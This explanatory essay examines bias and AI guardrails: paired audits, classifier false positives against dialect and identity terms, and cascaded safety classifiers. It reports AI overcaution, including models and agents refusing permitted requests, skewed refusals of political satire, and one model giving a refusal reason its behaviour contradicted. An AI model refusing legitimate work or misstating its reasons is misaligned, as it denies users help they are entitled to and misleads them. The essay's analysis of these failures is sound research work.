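The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. By convention, researchers take a z above about 1.96 as evidence of a real difference. Here p_A is 0.6, p_B is 0.5 and p is 0.55.

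| Letters per group | Standard error | z | How often a fair model would show a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 points | 1.0 | 31% of the time |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 2.0 | 4% of the time |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 4.5 | about once in 140,000 times |

The gap is indistinguishable from chance with 50 letters per group but clear with 1,000. An auditor would need nearly 400 letters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the conventional significance level.

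Real gaps are often smaller than ten points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made female and male versions of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary for each, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The male versions received estimates that were 1% to 2.8% higher on average in all ten combinations of model and role. The average difference was $899 for GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter's role. For a single CV, either version could receive the higher estimate, and every estimate was a salary that a real employer might offer.

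Part of that gap came from wording. The researchers had described the men with terms like "technical lead" and the women with terms like "people manager", because people often describe candidates that way. In a follow-up with identical descriptions, the name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate for men in three of four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. To fix the problem, a company would need to know which of these differences was causing it.

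### What guardrails miss even in a single text

Guardrails miss some bias that is visible in a single text, and better training could help them catch it. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly 47,000 texts from twelve datasets, including hate speech, stereotypes and sentences that link occupations with gender. Llama Guard 3 detected hateful and toxic text but missed stereotypes. Small models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task did well, although they were weaker on texts that target several groups at once. A company could use such a model to check its chatbot's output and catch a paragraph claiming that some nationality is lazy.

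Conversations are harder for guardrails to check. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had one model play a curious user who asked follow-up questions related to a stereotype without stating it outright. All six models they tested gave some biased answers. In some conversations, the first biased answer came only between the fifth and tenth turns, and bias could also disappear and come back. The researchers also counted answers that merely went along with a stereotyped view, which a guardrail may not detect without the earlier turns.

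A test with logic puzzles is closer to the case of the letters. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) used puzzles in neutral, stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions. Llama Guard 4 checked the puzzles together with a model's solutions and flagged at most three out of 504 in any run. All the flagged puzzles concerned health conditions, and the guardrail labelled them as defamation, a category meant for false claims about real people. The paper presents this as a failure to capture implicit bias. That criticism is somewhat unfair, because a correctly solved puzzle in which the nurse happens to be a woman isn't objectionable, and only a comparison between versions could show that a model solves the stereotyped ones more reliably.

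### Audits instead of filters

An auditor can make such comparisons with paired tests. The models in the hiring audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* answered each application with only "yes" or "no", so a guardrail would have had nothing to flag.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive, because any pair that gets the same answer twice drops out. GPT-3.5 gave different answers in only 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them it chose the white-sounding name, and in 443 the Black-sounding one. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.1% of the total. McNemar's test compares the two counts, b and c:

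χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

By chance, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and here it is about 186. Pairing also helps in small audits. Suppose a company tests its letter-writer with 100 pairs and gets different answers in 14, with 12 favouring group A and 2 favouring group B. The gap is ten points and χ² is 5.8, which is significant. With 100 unrelated applicants from each group, the same gap would give a z of only 1.4, which is not significant.

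The tester writes the applications, so the candidates in each pair are equally qualified, but invented applications may not resemble real ones. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points that appeared only after they added realistic details about the employer.

Monitoring live use avoids that problem. The UK government guidance recommends logging outputs for later analysis, which can reveal patterns that real-time classifiers miss. It also recommends measuring bias in a sample of the traffic. A control chart then shows whether a measurement has moved outside its normal range. If it stays outside, the system alerts the people responsible, and in critical applications it automatically reverts to the last version of the model known to be fair.

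Monitoring is slow when there are few letters to compare. If the chatbot writes 500 letters per group each week and the chart uses the usual limits of three standard errors, a weekly gap has to exceed 9.4 points to trigger an alert. A true gap of ten points would trigger one in only slightly more than half of all weeks. Pooling four weeks lowers the limit to 4.7 points, but by then the company has sent 4,000 letters. The company also needs to know each applicant's group, which it may not have asked for and may be reluctant to store. Because real applicants differ in their qualifications, a gap in live data is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias.

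These methods are audits because they assess a system over a period. An audit can show that about a hundred of the thousand applicants in group B missed out on a recommendation because of their group, but usually not which hundred, so its results can't determine which outputs a filter should block. The company has to change the model, the instructions or the activations, and perhaps reconsider the applications it has already rejected. New York City, for example, has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

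"Fairness shields", which researchers have begun to build, are a partial exception. They are meant for enforcement, where a system can intervene to keep outcomes within a target range. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes this from monitoring, where a system only observes outcomes and estimates how fair they are. According to *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026), one earlier design can guarantee that a sequence of decisions is fair at regular intervals. A shield can do this because, unlike an ordinary guardrail, it takes earlier decisions into account. If group B had fallen too far behind, the shield could change the next rejection in that group to a recommendation.

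This works for a yes-or-no decision about people whose group the system knows. It is much harder to apply to stories, medical explanations or political summaries, where nobody has defined what should be equal. Even in hiring, a shield would change the decision on one applicant because of how the model had treated earlier applicants. A rejected candidate from group A with the same qualifications could reasonably call that unfair.

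## Whose acceptable speech guardrails block

A guardrail's false positives tend to fall more heavily on some people than on others, which makes them harder to accept. A classifier learns from its training data to associate certain words with abuse, including the names of groups that people abuse and ordinary dialect words that annotators misread as abusive. A guardrail can therefore block a harmless text because of who wrote it or whom it mentions.

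### How a classifier learns the words instead of the abuse

Suppose annotators have labelled 10,000 of 100,000 comments as abusive. The word "queer" appears in 2% of the abusive comments, because people often abuse others over their sexuality, and in 0.2% of the acceptable ones. The word is therefore in 200 abusive comments and 180 acceptable ones. A classifier that used only this word would give any comment containing it a 53% chance of being abusive, compared with 10% for comments in general. A real classifier also processes the rest of the sentence, but in "I'm queer and I live in Leeds" the rest provides little evidence either way.

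Researchers had already found this problem with identity words such as "woman", "atheist" and "queer". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) then showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that it also affects dialect, even when the text mentions no group. They studied two collections of tweets that developers often used to train hate-speech classifiers, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In the first collection, tweets in African American English were much more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42).

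They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. Yet the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for Black users.

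Part of this gap follows from the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute, because annotators had marked a larger share of the African American English tweets as offensive. So a lot depends on whether those labels were right.

Sap and colleagues tested this by having people rate 1,351 tweets again. When raters saw only the text, they judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when raters also learned the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they had to consider the author's likely race. Some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the raters were white. Still, a good part of the "offensive" labels seems to have come from missing context.

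*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. *Syntax and prejudice* (Mastromattei, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding each sentence's grammatical structure to a classifier's input didn't solve the problem. The classifier outperformed other classifiers on standard tests, but it still relied too heavily on identity terms in its decisions on new posts about Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election.

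### Tests of newer guardrails

Guardrails such as Llama Guard are much larger than those classifiers and can make better use of context. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guardrails with six general-purpose models on the same texts. It used about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks, and roughly half were harmful. One benchmark contains toxic statements about social groups alongside harmless mentions of them. The guardrails raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more harmful text outside the categories their makers had documented. Among the general models, the small Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo 2 flagged 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

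In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined which groups such errors affect. For their audit, they took sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin from about 100,000 English web pages in Common Crawl, and ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on them.

Two of the filters were word lists. One contained slurs from Hatebase, and the other was the mostly sexual blocklist that the makers of C4 had used. The other two filters were classifiers, one from the Dolma corpus and one called HateBERT. The three guardrails, all of similar size, were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

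They measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other. Both agreed more with the C4 blocklist (about 0.50) than with Llama Guard (0.34 and 0.30, respectively). Stranisci and colleagues read this as a sign that guardrails respond to the same words as blocklists. But a guardrail that interpreted every sentence correctly would also agree with a list of sexual words if its policy prohibited sexual content.

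Some of the disagreement comes from differences in policy. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the representation of groups. Companies that install different guardrails may therefore block quite different things.

The percentages below show how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned a given group.

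| | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men | Central America | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase slur list | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| C4 blocklist | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 | 99.3 | 46.4 |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 | 95.9 | 6.5 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 | 65.9 | 26.9 |
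| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 | 98.7 | 37.9 |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than mentions of the comparison groups. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the filters do the same, but only the C4 blocklist flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often, and the two classifiers flagged both at about the same rate.

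### Where the sentences came from

These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the researchers calculated them on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. This selection also affects the comparison between groups. The C4 blocklist had caught 76.8% of the transgender sentences in this set and 48.5% of the cisgender ones, so the transgender sentences were more likely to contain a sexual word.

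This alone could explain Qwen3Guard's gap. If it had flagged 90% of the sentences that the blocklist caught and none of the others, it would have flagged 69% of the transgender sentences and 44% of the cisgender ones, almost exactly the actual figures. The same rule gives 55% for women and 43% for men, again very close. For Llama Guard, the equivalent calculation gives 34% for transgender sentences, four points below the actual 38.1%. Most of the guardrails' gap may therefore reflect how the sentences got into the sample. The guardrails were following their policies if many of the sentences the blocklist caught were pornographic, but were repeating its mistakes if those sentences were harmless.

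The audit also covered 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Guardrails flagged about 1.5% to 4.2% of them, depending on the guardrail. The researchers broke these flags down only by type of harm, not by group, so the audit doesn't show how guardrails treat more ordinary writing about transgender people.

The Central American figures need even more caution. A region needed only 50 sentences to enter the analysis, and three quite different systems flagged 96–99% of the sentences about Central America. This suggests that the sample was a batch of very similar texts, perhaps adverts from a few websites, because Llama Guard is unlikely to block nearly every sentence about Guatemala.

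Two linguistics students checked the flags by deciding whether they would remove each of 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. The students were also judging what belongs in a collection of documents, and that standard is more permissive than the one for what a chatbot should write.

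The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46 because both wanted to keep most sentences and would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. They wrote that 41 sentences should be removed because they treated sex workers as commodities, and that 22 should be kept because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both reasons applied to adverts for sexual services, so even people who care about the same group can disagree about what would protect it.

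The audit is therefore good evidence that guardrails flag a lot of text that some careful readers would keep, but weaker evidence that the guardrails discriminate against a group when everything else is equal.

Guardrails can also miss harmful requests more often in some languages than in others. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on requests to write misinformation in different languages. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, but often 30–50% in other languages. Guardrails may therefore protect speakers of some languages less and block more acceptable speech from speakers of others.

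### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the failure to answer an acceptable request, whether the model declines or a guardrail blocks it. XSTest measures it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale, and its subset OR-Bench-Hard contains requests that leading models often refused.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard on six models available in August 2026. Refusal rates on XSTest were only 0.4–2.8%, so the test has become too easy to distinguish the models. Their refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard still differed widely.

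| Model | Share of OR-Bench-Hard requests the model refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% |

Claude Opus 5 refused the fewest requests, but a separate Anthropic classifier blocked another 17.4%. Together they rejected 23.6%, which moves Opus 5 from first place to fourth. Some of those blocks may be deliberate caution about subjects such as biology, but counting only the model's refusals would miss nearly three quarters of the failures users experience.

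AI agents, which carry out tasks, also tend to be too cautious. On the *SteerBench-Work* benchmark (2026), models held back in 28.1% of cases where they should have acted, but acted in only 1.0% of cases where they should have held back. About half of the scenarios were designed to provoke over-refusal, so the rate of over-refusal in everyday work is probably lower.

### Refusals to criticise governments

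These benchmarks measure how often models refuse, but not which people or subjects the refusals affect. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined this for political speech in July 2026. It asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, although the requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

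The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 16% and 59%. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of each group, and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

The Oversight Board had switched off the cloud providers' content filters and received no error codes from content moderation, so the refusals came from the models, and outside filters can't easily explain the gap. The board could not determine the causes, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report. The board suggests that weak associations learned from training data might explain some of the differences, and that post-training more likely explains the consistent ones. It also considers deliberate restrictions possible.

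Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Local law alone would not explain this gap. The model more likely learned to treat the whole subject of China and Taiwan as sensitive, though the results can't show at which stage of training.

A model's stated reason for refusing may not match its behavior. When asked for protest flyers about Turkey's president, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it couldn't make them about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. An ordinary guardrail around such a model could only add to these refusals, because it can't write the flyers that the model declined to write.

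### One blocked name

In late 2024, by contrast, a rule outside the model stopped ChatGPT from writing certain names that the model itself could write. Users noticed that the chatbot broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and prevented the name from appearing in responses. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company said the tool had flagged the name to protect privacy. This explanation fits an observation by Willison (2024), a software developer, that the fault affected only the consumer apps and not the programming interface through which companies use the same models. The rule must therefore have been outside the model. OpenAI soon fixed the fault for "David Mayer", but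 The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that several of the other names still triggered an error.

This suggests that the list was intentional and that only the entry for Mayer was a mistake. Several people on it had complained that ChatGPT had defamed them. For instance, the chatbot had invented damaging claims about Hood, an Australian mayor. OpenAI did not explain how "David Mayer" got onto the list, and users had no evidence for their theories about a member of the Rothschild family.

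The rule protected Hood from further false claims, but it also blocked every true statement that included the name. It affected everyone else who shared a blocked name, because a name alone doesn't identify a person. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, attackers can also exploit such rules. Somebody could, for example, hide a blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

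### When wrongful blocks are worth accepting

Defenders of strict guardrails can reply that some wrongful blocking is a fair price for preventing severe harm. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a wrongful block. Blocking has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B / (B + M)

If letting a harmful output through is a thousand times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the guardrail should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. For instructions on making a pathogen, even a ratio of a thousand may be too low. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology prompts, scores a model by its refusal rate on requests that could also serve a harmful purpose, minus its refusal rate on harmless requests. This gives the two rates equal weight, so someone worried about a pandemic could reasonably prefer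 a model that refuses more but scores lower.

The argument is weaker for guardrails meant to reduce unfairness, because wrongful blocks can themselves be unfair. A chemist who can't get an answer about toxins loses some time, but the guardrail protects everyone, including the chemist, from a catastrophe. A guardrail against prejudice may block the most answers for the people it is supposed to protect.

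Suppose a chatbot writes 20,000 answers that mention transgender people, of which 100 are demeaning. The guardrail catches 90 of those, but it also blocks 5% of the acceptable answers about transgender people, compared with 1% of acceptable answers about everyone else. It therefore blocks 995 of these acceptable answers, perhaps including medical information and advice on coming out, or about 11 for every demeaning answer it stops. Some transgender users might still accept this, because an insult can do more damage than a refusal. But missing a demeaning answer is no longer a thousand times as harmful as wrongly blocking an acceptable one, and the guardrail has added a bias by blocking acceptable answers about transgender people at five times the rate for everyone else.

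The benefit may also be small, because a guardrail that checks one answer at a time misses most implicit bias. Making it stricter would mainly block more acceptable speech.

A guardrail can do better if it targets one clearly defined fault and still gives the user an answer. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) tested guardrails for summaries in many languages. According to human raters, the guardrails reduced the share of summaries that assumed someone's gender from 70% to 24%, and the share that misgendered someone from 26% to 14%. The quality of the summaries did not suffer. An assumption about gender can be seen in a single text, and the system can avoid it without withholding the summary.

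Better classifiers might also reduce wrongful blocks. Islam and colleagues trained a guardrail using a model that develops the most plausible harmless and harmful readings of a request and compares them. This should help with a sentence like "I'm queer and I live in Leeds", which is hard to read as harmful, but they measured overall accuracy, not errors by group. A company can check for such errors by running paired tests on its guardrail.

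## What happens when guardrails are stacked

A company whose guardrail misses too much can add more. Its chatbot might end up with a blocklist, a toxicity classifier, a privacy filter and a language model that checks every answer against a written policy. A system is brittle if a small change in its input, context or components can cause a large or unexpected failure of the whole. Extra layers sometimes make a system less brittle, but they also add wrongful blocks, and the connections between them can fail in ways that no single layer would.

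### The case for a second guardrail

The idea of building a reliable system from unreliable parts goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. According to Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, von Neumann was working on a computer with thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes when he proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. Engineers later also used redundancy to calculate reliability. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and its backup has the same chance and fails independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

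The same arithmetic applies to guardrails. Usually any guardrail can block an output by itself, so a harmful output gets through only if every guardrail misses it, while an acceptable output has to pass them all. The table assumes that each guardrail misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Guardrails | Harmful outputs that all of them miss | Acceptable outputs that at least one blocks |
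|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |

The last column is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of guardrails. The total for five guardrails could range from 2%, if they all blocked the same acceptable outputs, to 10%, if no two blocked the same one. Five suppliers could each truthfully advertise a 2% false-positive rate while their combined guardrails blocked almost one in ten acceptable answers.

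If guardrails wrongly block answers about one group more often than answers about others, stacking them also widens that gap. The guardrail in the earlier example blocks 5% of acceptable answers about transgender people and 1% of those about everyone else. Five such guardrails with independent errors would block 22.6% and 4.9%, so the gap would grow from 4 percentage points to nearly 18.

### Why guardrails miss the same things

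The miss rates in the table are far too optimistic, because one guardrail's misses tend to overlap with another's. If two guardrails have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful outputs that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both rates are 10% and ρ is 0, the pair misses 1%. If ρ is 0.5, it misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second guardrail catches 90% of harmful outputs when used alone, but only 45% of those that get past the first.

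Stacked guardrails may miss the same outputs because they were trained on the same labelled texts, built from the same open language model, or designed around similar lists of forbidden categories. If the annotators of a popular dataset marked politely worded stereotypes as acceptable, every guardrail trained on it will tend to let them through. An identical copy of a guardrail catches nothing new. The Ariane 5 rocket carried an identical backup guidance computer in 1996, but a number too large for the software shut down both computers, and the rocket broke up.

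Even guardrails from separate teams will share misses, because some texts are hard for all of them. Software engineers found the same problem in experiments in which several teams wrote the same program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases clearly more often than they would have by chance.

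Littlewood and colleagues explain this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both versions fail on a random input is

E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, the square of the average failure rate, is the probability that both guardrails would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

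Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's harmful outputs are slurs and threats, which a typical guardrail misses 2% of the time, and 10% are polite stereotypes, which it misses 82% of the time. The guardrail's average miss rate is still 10%.

| | One guardrail misses | Two both miss | Five all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs and threats | 2% | 0.04% | almost none |
| Polite stereotypes | 82% | 67% | 37% |
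| All harmful outputs | 10% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

One guardrail already catches slurs well, and adding more catches nearly all of them, but five together still let through more than a third of the stereotypes. Downer makes a similar point about jet engines built to withstand birds of less than four pounds. A 20-pound swan will stress all of them, however different their designs.

A second guardrail helps much more if it is good at what the first finds hard. Suppose the second misses 10% of the slurs and 10% of the stereotypes. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but the pair now misses only 1% of harmful outputs. The small models that Majumdar and colleagues trained to detect stereotypes might complement Llama Guard 3 in this way, which detected hateful text but missed stereotypes. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues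 similarly conclude that the combined value of methods for finding software faults depends on how good each method is and how far their results depend on one another.

Redundancy can still help when errors overlap. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable any particular combination will be.

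No combination of ordinary guardrails would catch the difference in recommendation rates between the recruiter's two groups of applicants, because each guardrail checks one letter at a time. Adding more guardrails would only block more acceptable letters.

### Layers that interfere with one another

Measuring each layer separately can also underestimate how often the full stack makes errors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a stack of safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from its individual layers.

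Each layer may change what the next one receives. Suppose a privacy filter removes applicants' names from the recruiter's letters, and a later fairness monitor uses those names to estimate each applicant's group. Both components work as designed, but the monitor can no longer compare the groups. Text that the software adds can also interfere with a guardrail. For example, retrieved documents can change its verdict even when they are harmless.

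A working layer can also hide another's failure. Downer describes the rudder control of the Boeing 737, in which one sliding part did most of the work and a second lay in reserve. In 1995, the US aviation regulator criticised the design because the reserve part could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. A guardrail behind a good first filter can fail unnoticed in much the same way, because few harmful outputs reach it and the system's results look almost the same whether it works or not.

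Developers also have to anticipate how a component will fail. A Boeing 777 leaving Perth in 2005 had a backup for a faulty sensor, but its designers had assumed that a failed sensor would give zero volts. This one gave a high voltage, which the computer mishandled, and the aircraft pitched upwards. A guardrail may fail by giving no verdict at all, as one did in about a fifth of cases when She and colleagues had it reason for longer. Software that counts a missing verdict as "safe" would let those outputs through unchecked, while counting it as "unsafe" would block them all.

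Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran into several of these problems while measuring how four defences affected ordinary use. The defences are meant to keep planted text out of the long-term memory of AI agents, but the conversations in the study contained no planted text, so every block was a false alarm. One defence searched messages for suspicious phrases, and another checked where each message came from. A third had a language model judge each message before the agent stored anything from it. The fourth, called a reranker, had the model judge each stored memory whenever the agent retrieved it to answer a question.

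Bhowmik stacked the defences by wrapping each one around the next. The reranker was built to access the memory store directly, but another defence now stood in between, so the reranker failed on every question. The failure produced an error message, so Bhowmik could fix the problem before the final runs.

Other faults gave no warning. An earlier version of the code counted a failed call to the language model as a verdict of "safe". The memory software wrote the current date into its prompts, so the same conversation produced different memories on different days. For one conversation, code that originally stored 282 memories later stored only 225, which Bhowmik attributes to a change in the model the provider hosted.

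With these faults corrected, the costs were modest:

| Defence | What it blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Nothing | 0% |
| Origin check | Nothing | 0% |
| Message check | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of retrieved memories | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories | 4.5% |

None of the defences detectably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. An earlier version reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Most of that loss came from running the reranker condition on a different model from the comparison condition, a mistake that raised no error either.

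The reranker also interfered more often than the accuracy figures suggested. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, so although the reranker dropped 2.2% of memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In an audit of 50 drops, 48 had no justification in the memory's content, and 26 of those 48 removed a memory relevant to the question. In three of those 26 cases, the agent answered incorrectly with the reranker but correctly without it.

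Stacking therefore increased only token use in these runs, which counts in its favour. However, two of the defences never blocked anything and a third blocked only three messages per run, so the study had little chance of detecting whether wrongful blocks add up across defences. The study's clearest warning is that the connections between the defences caused a more serious failure than any defence did alone.

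### Gemini's image generator

A correction for bias can make a system brittle. In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could generate images of people. According to Gizmodo (2024), it produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

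Google published its own explanation the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) writes that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want everyone in the pictures to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, so the model overcompensated. Raghavan adds that the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts.

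Google was trying to prevent a bias that shows only across many images, but its tuning had to change individual pictures, and whether a change was appropriate depended on the prompt. An adjustment that made sense for a picture of soldiers could be absurd once the prompt specified a country and a date.

Raghavan calls the correction "tuning" and doesn't specify whether Google changed the model, its instructions or a separate component, so the case is weak evidence about stacked filters. It is better evidence that two measures against harmful output can fail in opposite directions within one product. One measure changed pictures that it should have left alone, the other withheld pictures that few people would have objected to, and making either stricter would not have corrected the other.

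### Cascades

Guardrails can also be stacked so that only some of them can block an answer. In a cascade, a fast first check screens everything and sends only doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate check, which decides whether to block. The first check can be oversensitive because its false alarms use extra computing time but don't block answers by themselves.

The table compares two ways of combining guardrails, using the earlier example of a million outputs, 5,000 of them harmful. Each guardrail catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

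| Arrangement | Correlation of errors | Harmful outputs missed | Acceptable outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | – | 500 | 9,950 |
| Either of two can block | 0 | 50 | 19,800 |
| Either of two can block | 0.5 | 275 | 14,875 |
| Both must flag the output | 0 | 950 | 100 |
| Both must flag the output | 0.5 | 725 | 5,025 |

Blocking an output only when both checks flag it greatly reduces wrongful blocks but lets more harmful outputs through. A cascade, which runs the second check only on outputs the first one flags, limits these extra misses by making the first check very sensitive. If the first check flags 99% of harmful outputs and 10% of acceptable ones, the pair misses at most 550 harmful outputs and wrongly blocks no more than the second check would alone. The second check, which is more expensive to run, then processes only about a tenth of the outputs.

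Anthropic uses a cascade in its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, had no cascade. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic had earlier described the rise in refusals as not statistically significant.

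Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later designs on computing cost and on the share of real queries they refused.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first row | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks the answer together with the question | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
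| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Checking the question and answer together came with about half as many refusals but used more compute. The first cascade then cut compute by a factor of 5.4 and left refusals almost unchanged. Some of that saving came from a newer classifier, which cut compute by a factor of three without any cascade. The cascade itself also saves compute, because its small classifier uses about a third as much as the larger one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. Together, the two use 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger one on everything.

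The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, which needs very little extra computation because it reads activations that Claude has already computed. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic describes, to 0.05%, is measured against the 0.38% reported for the 2025 version. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for separate input and output checks, and the previous cascade refused even fewer queries. These experiments are strong evidence that a cascade saves computing, but weaker evidence that it reduces false positives, since most of that improvement came before the cascade.

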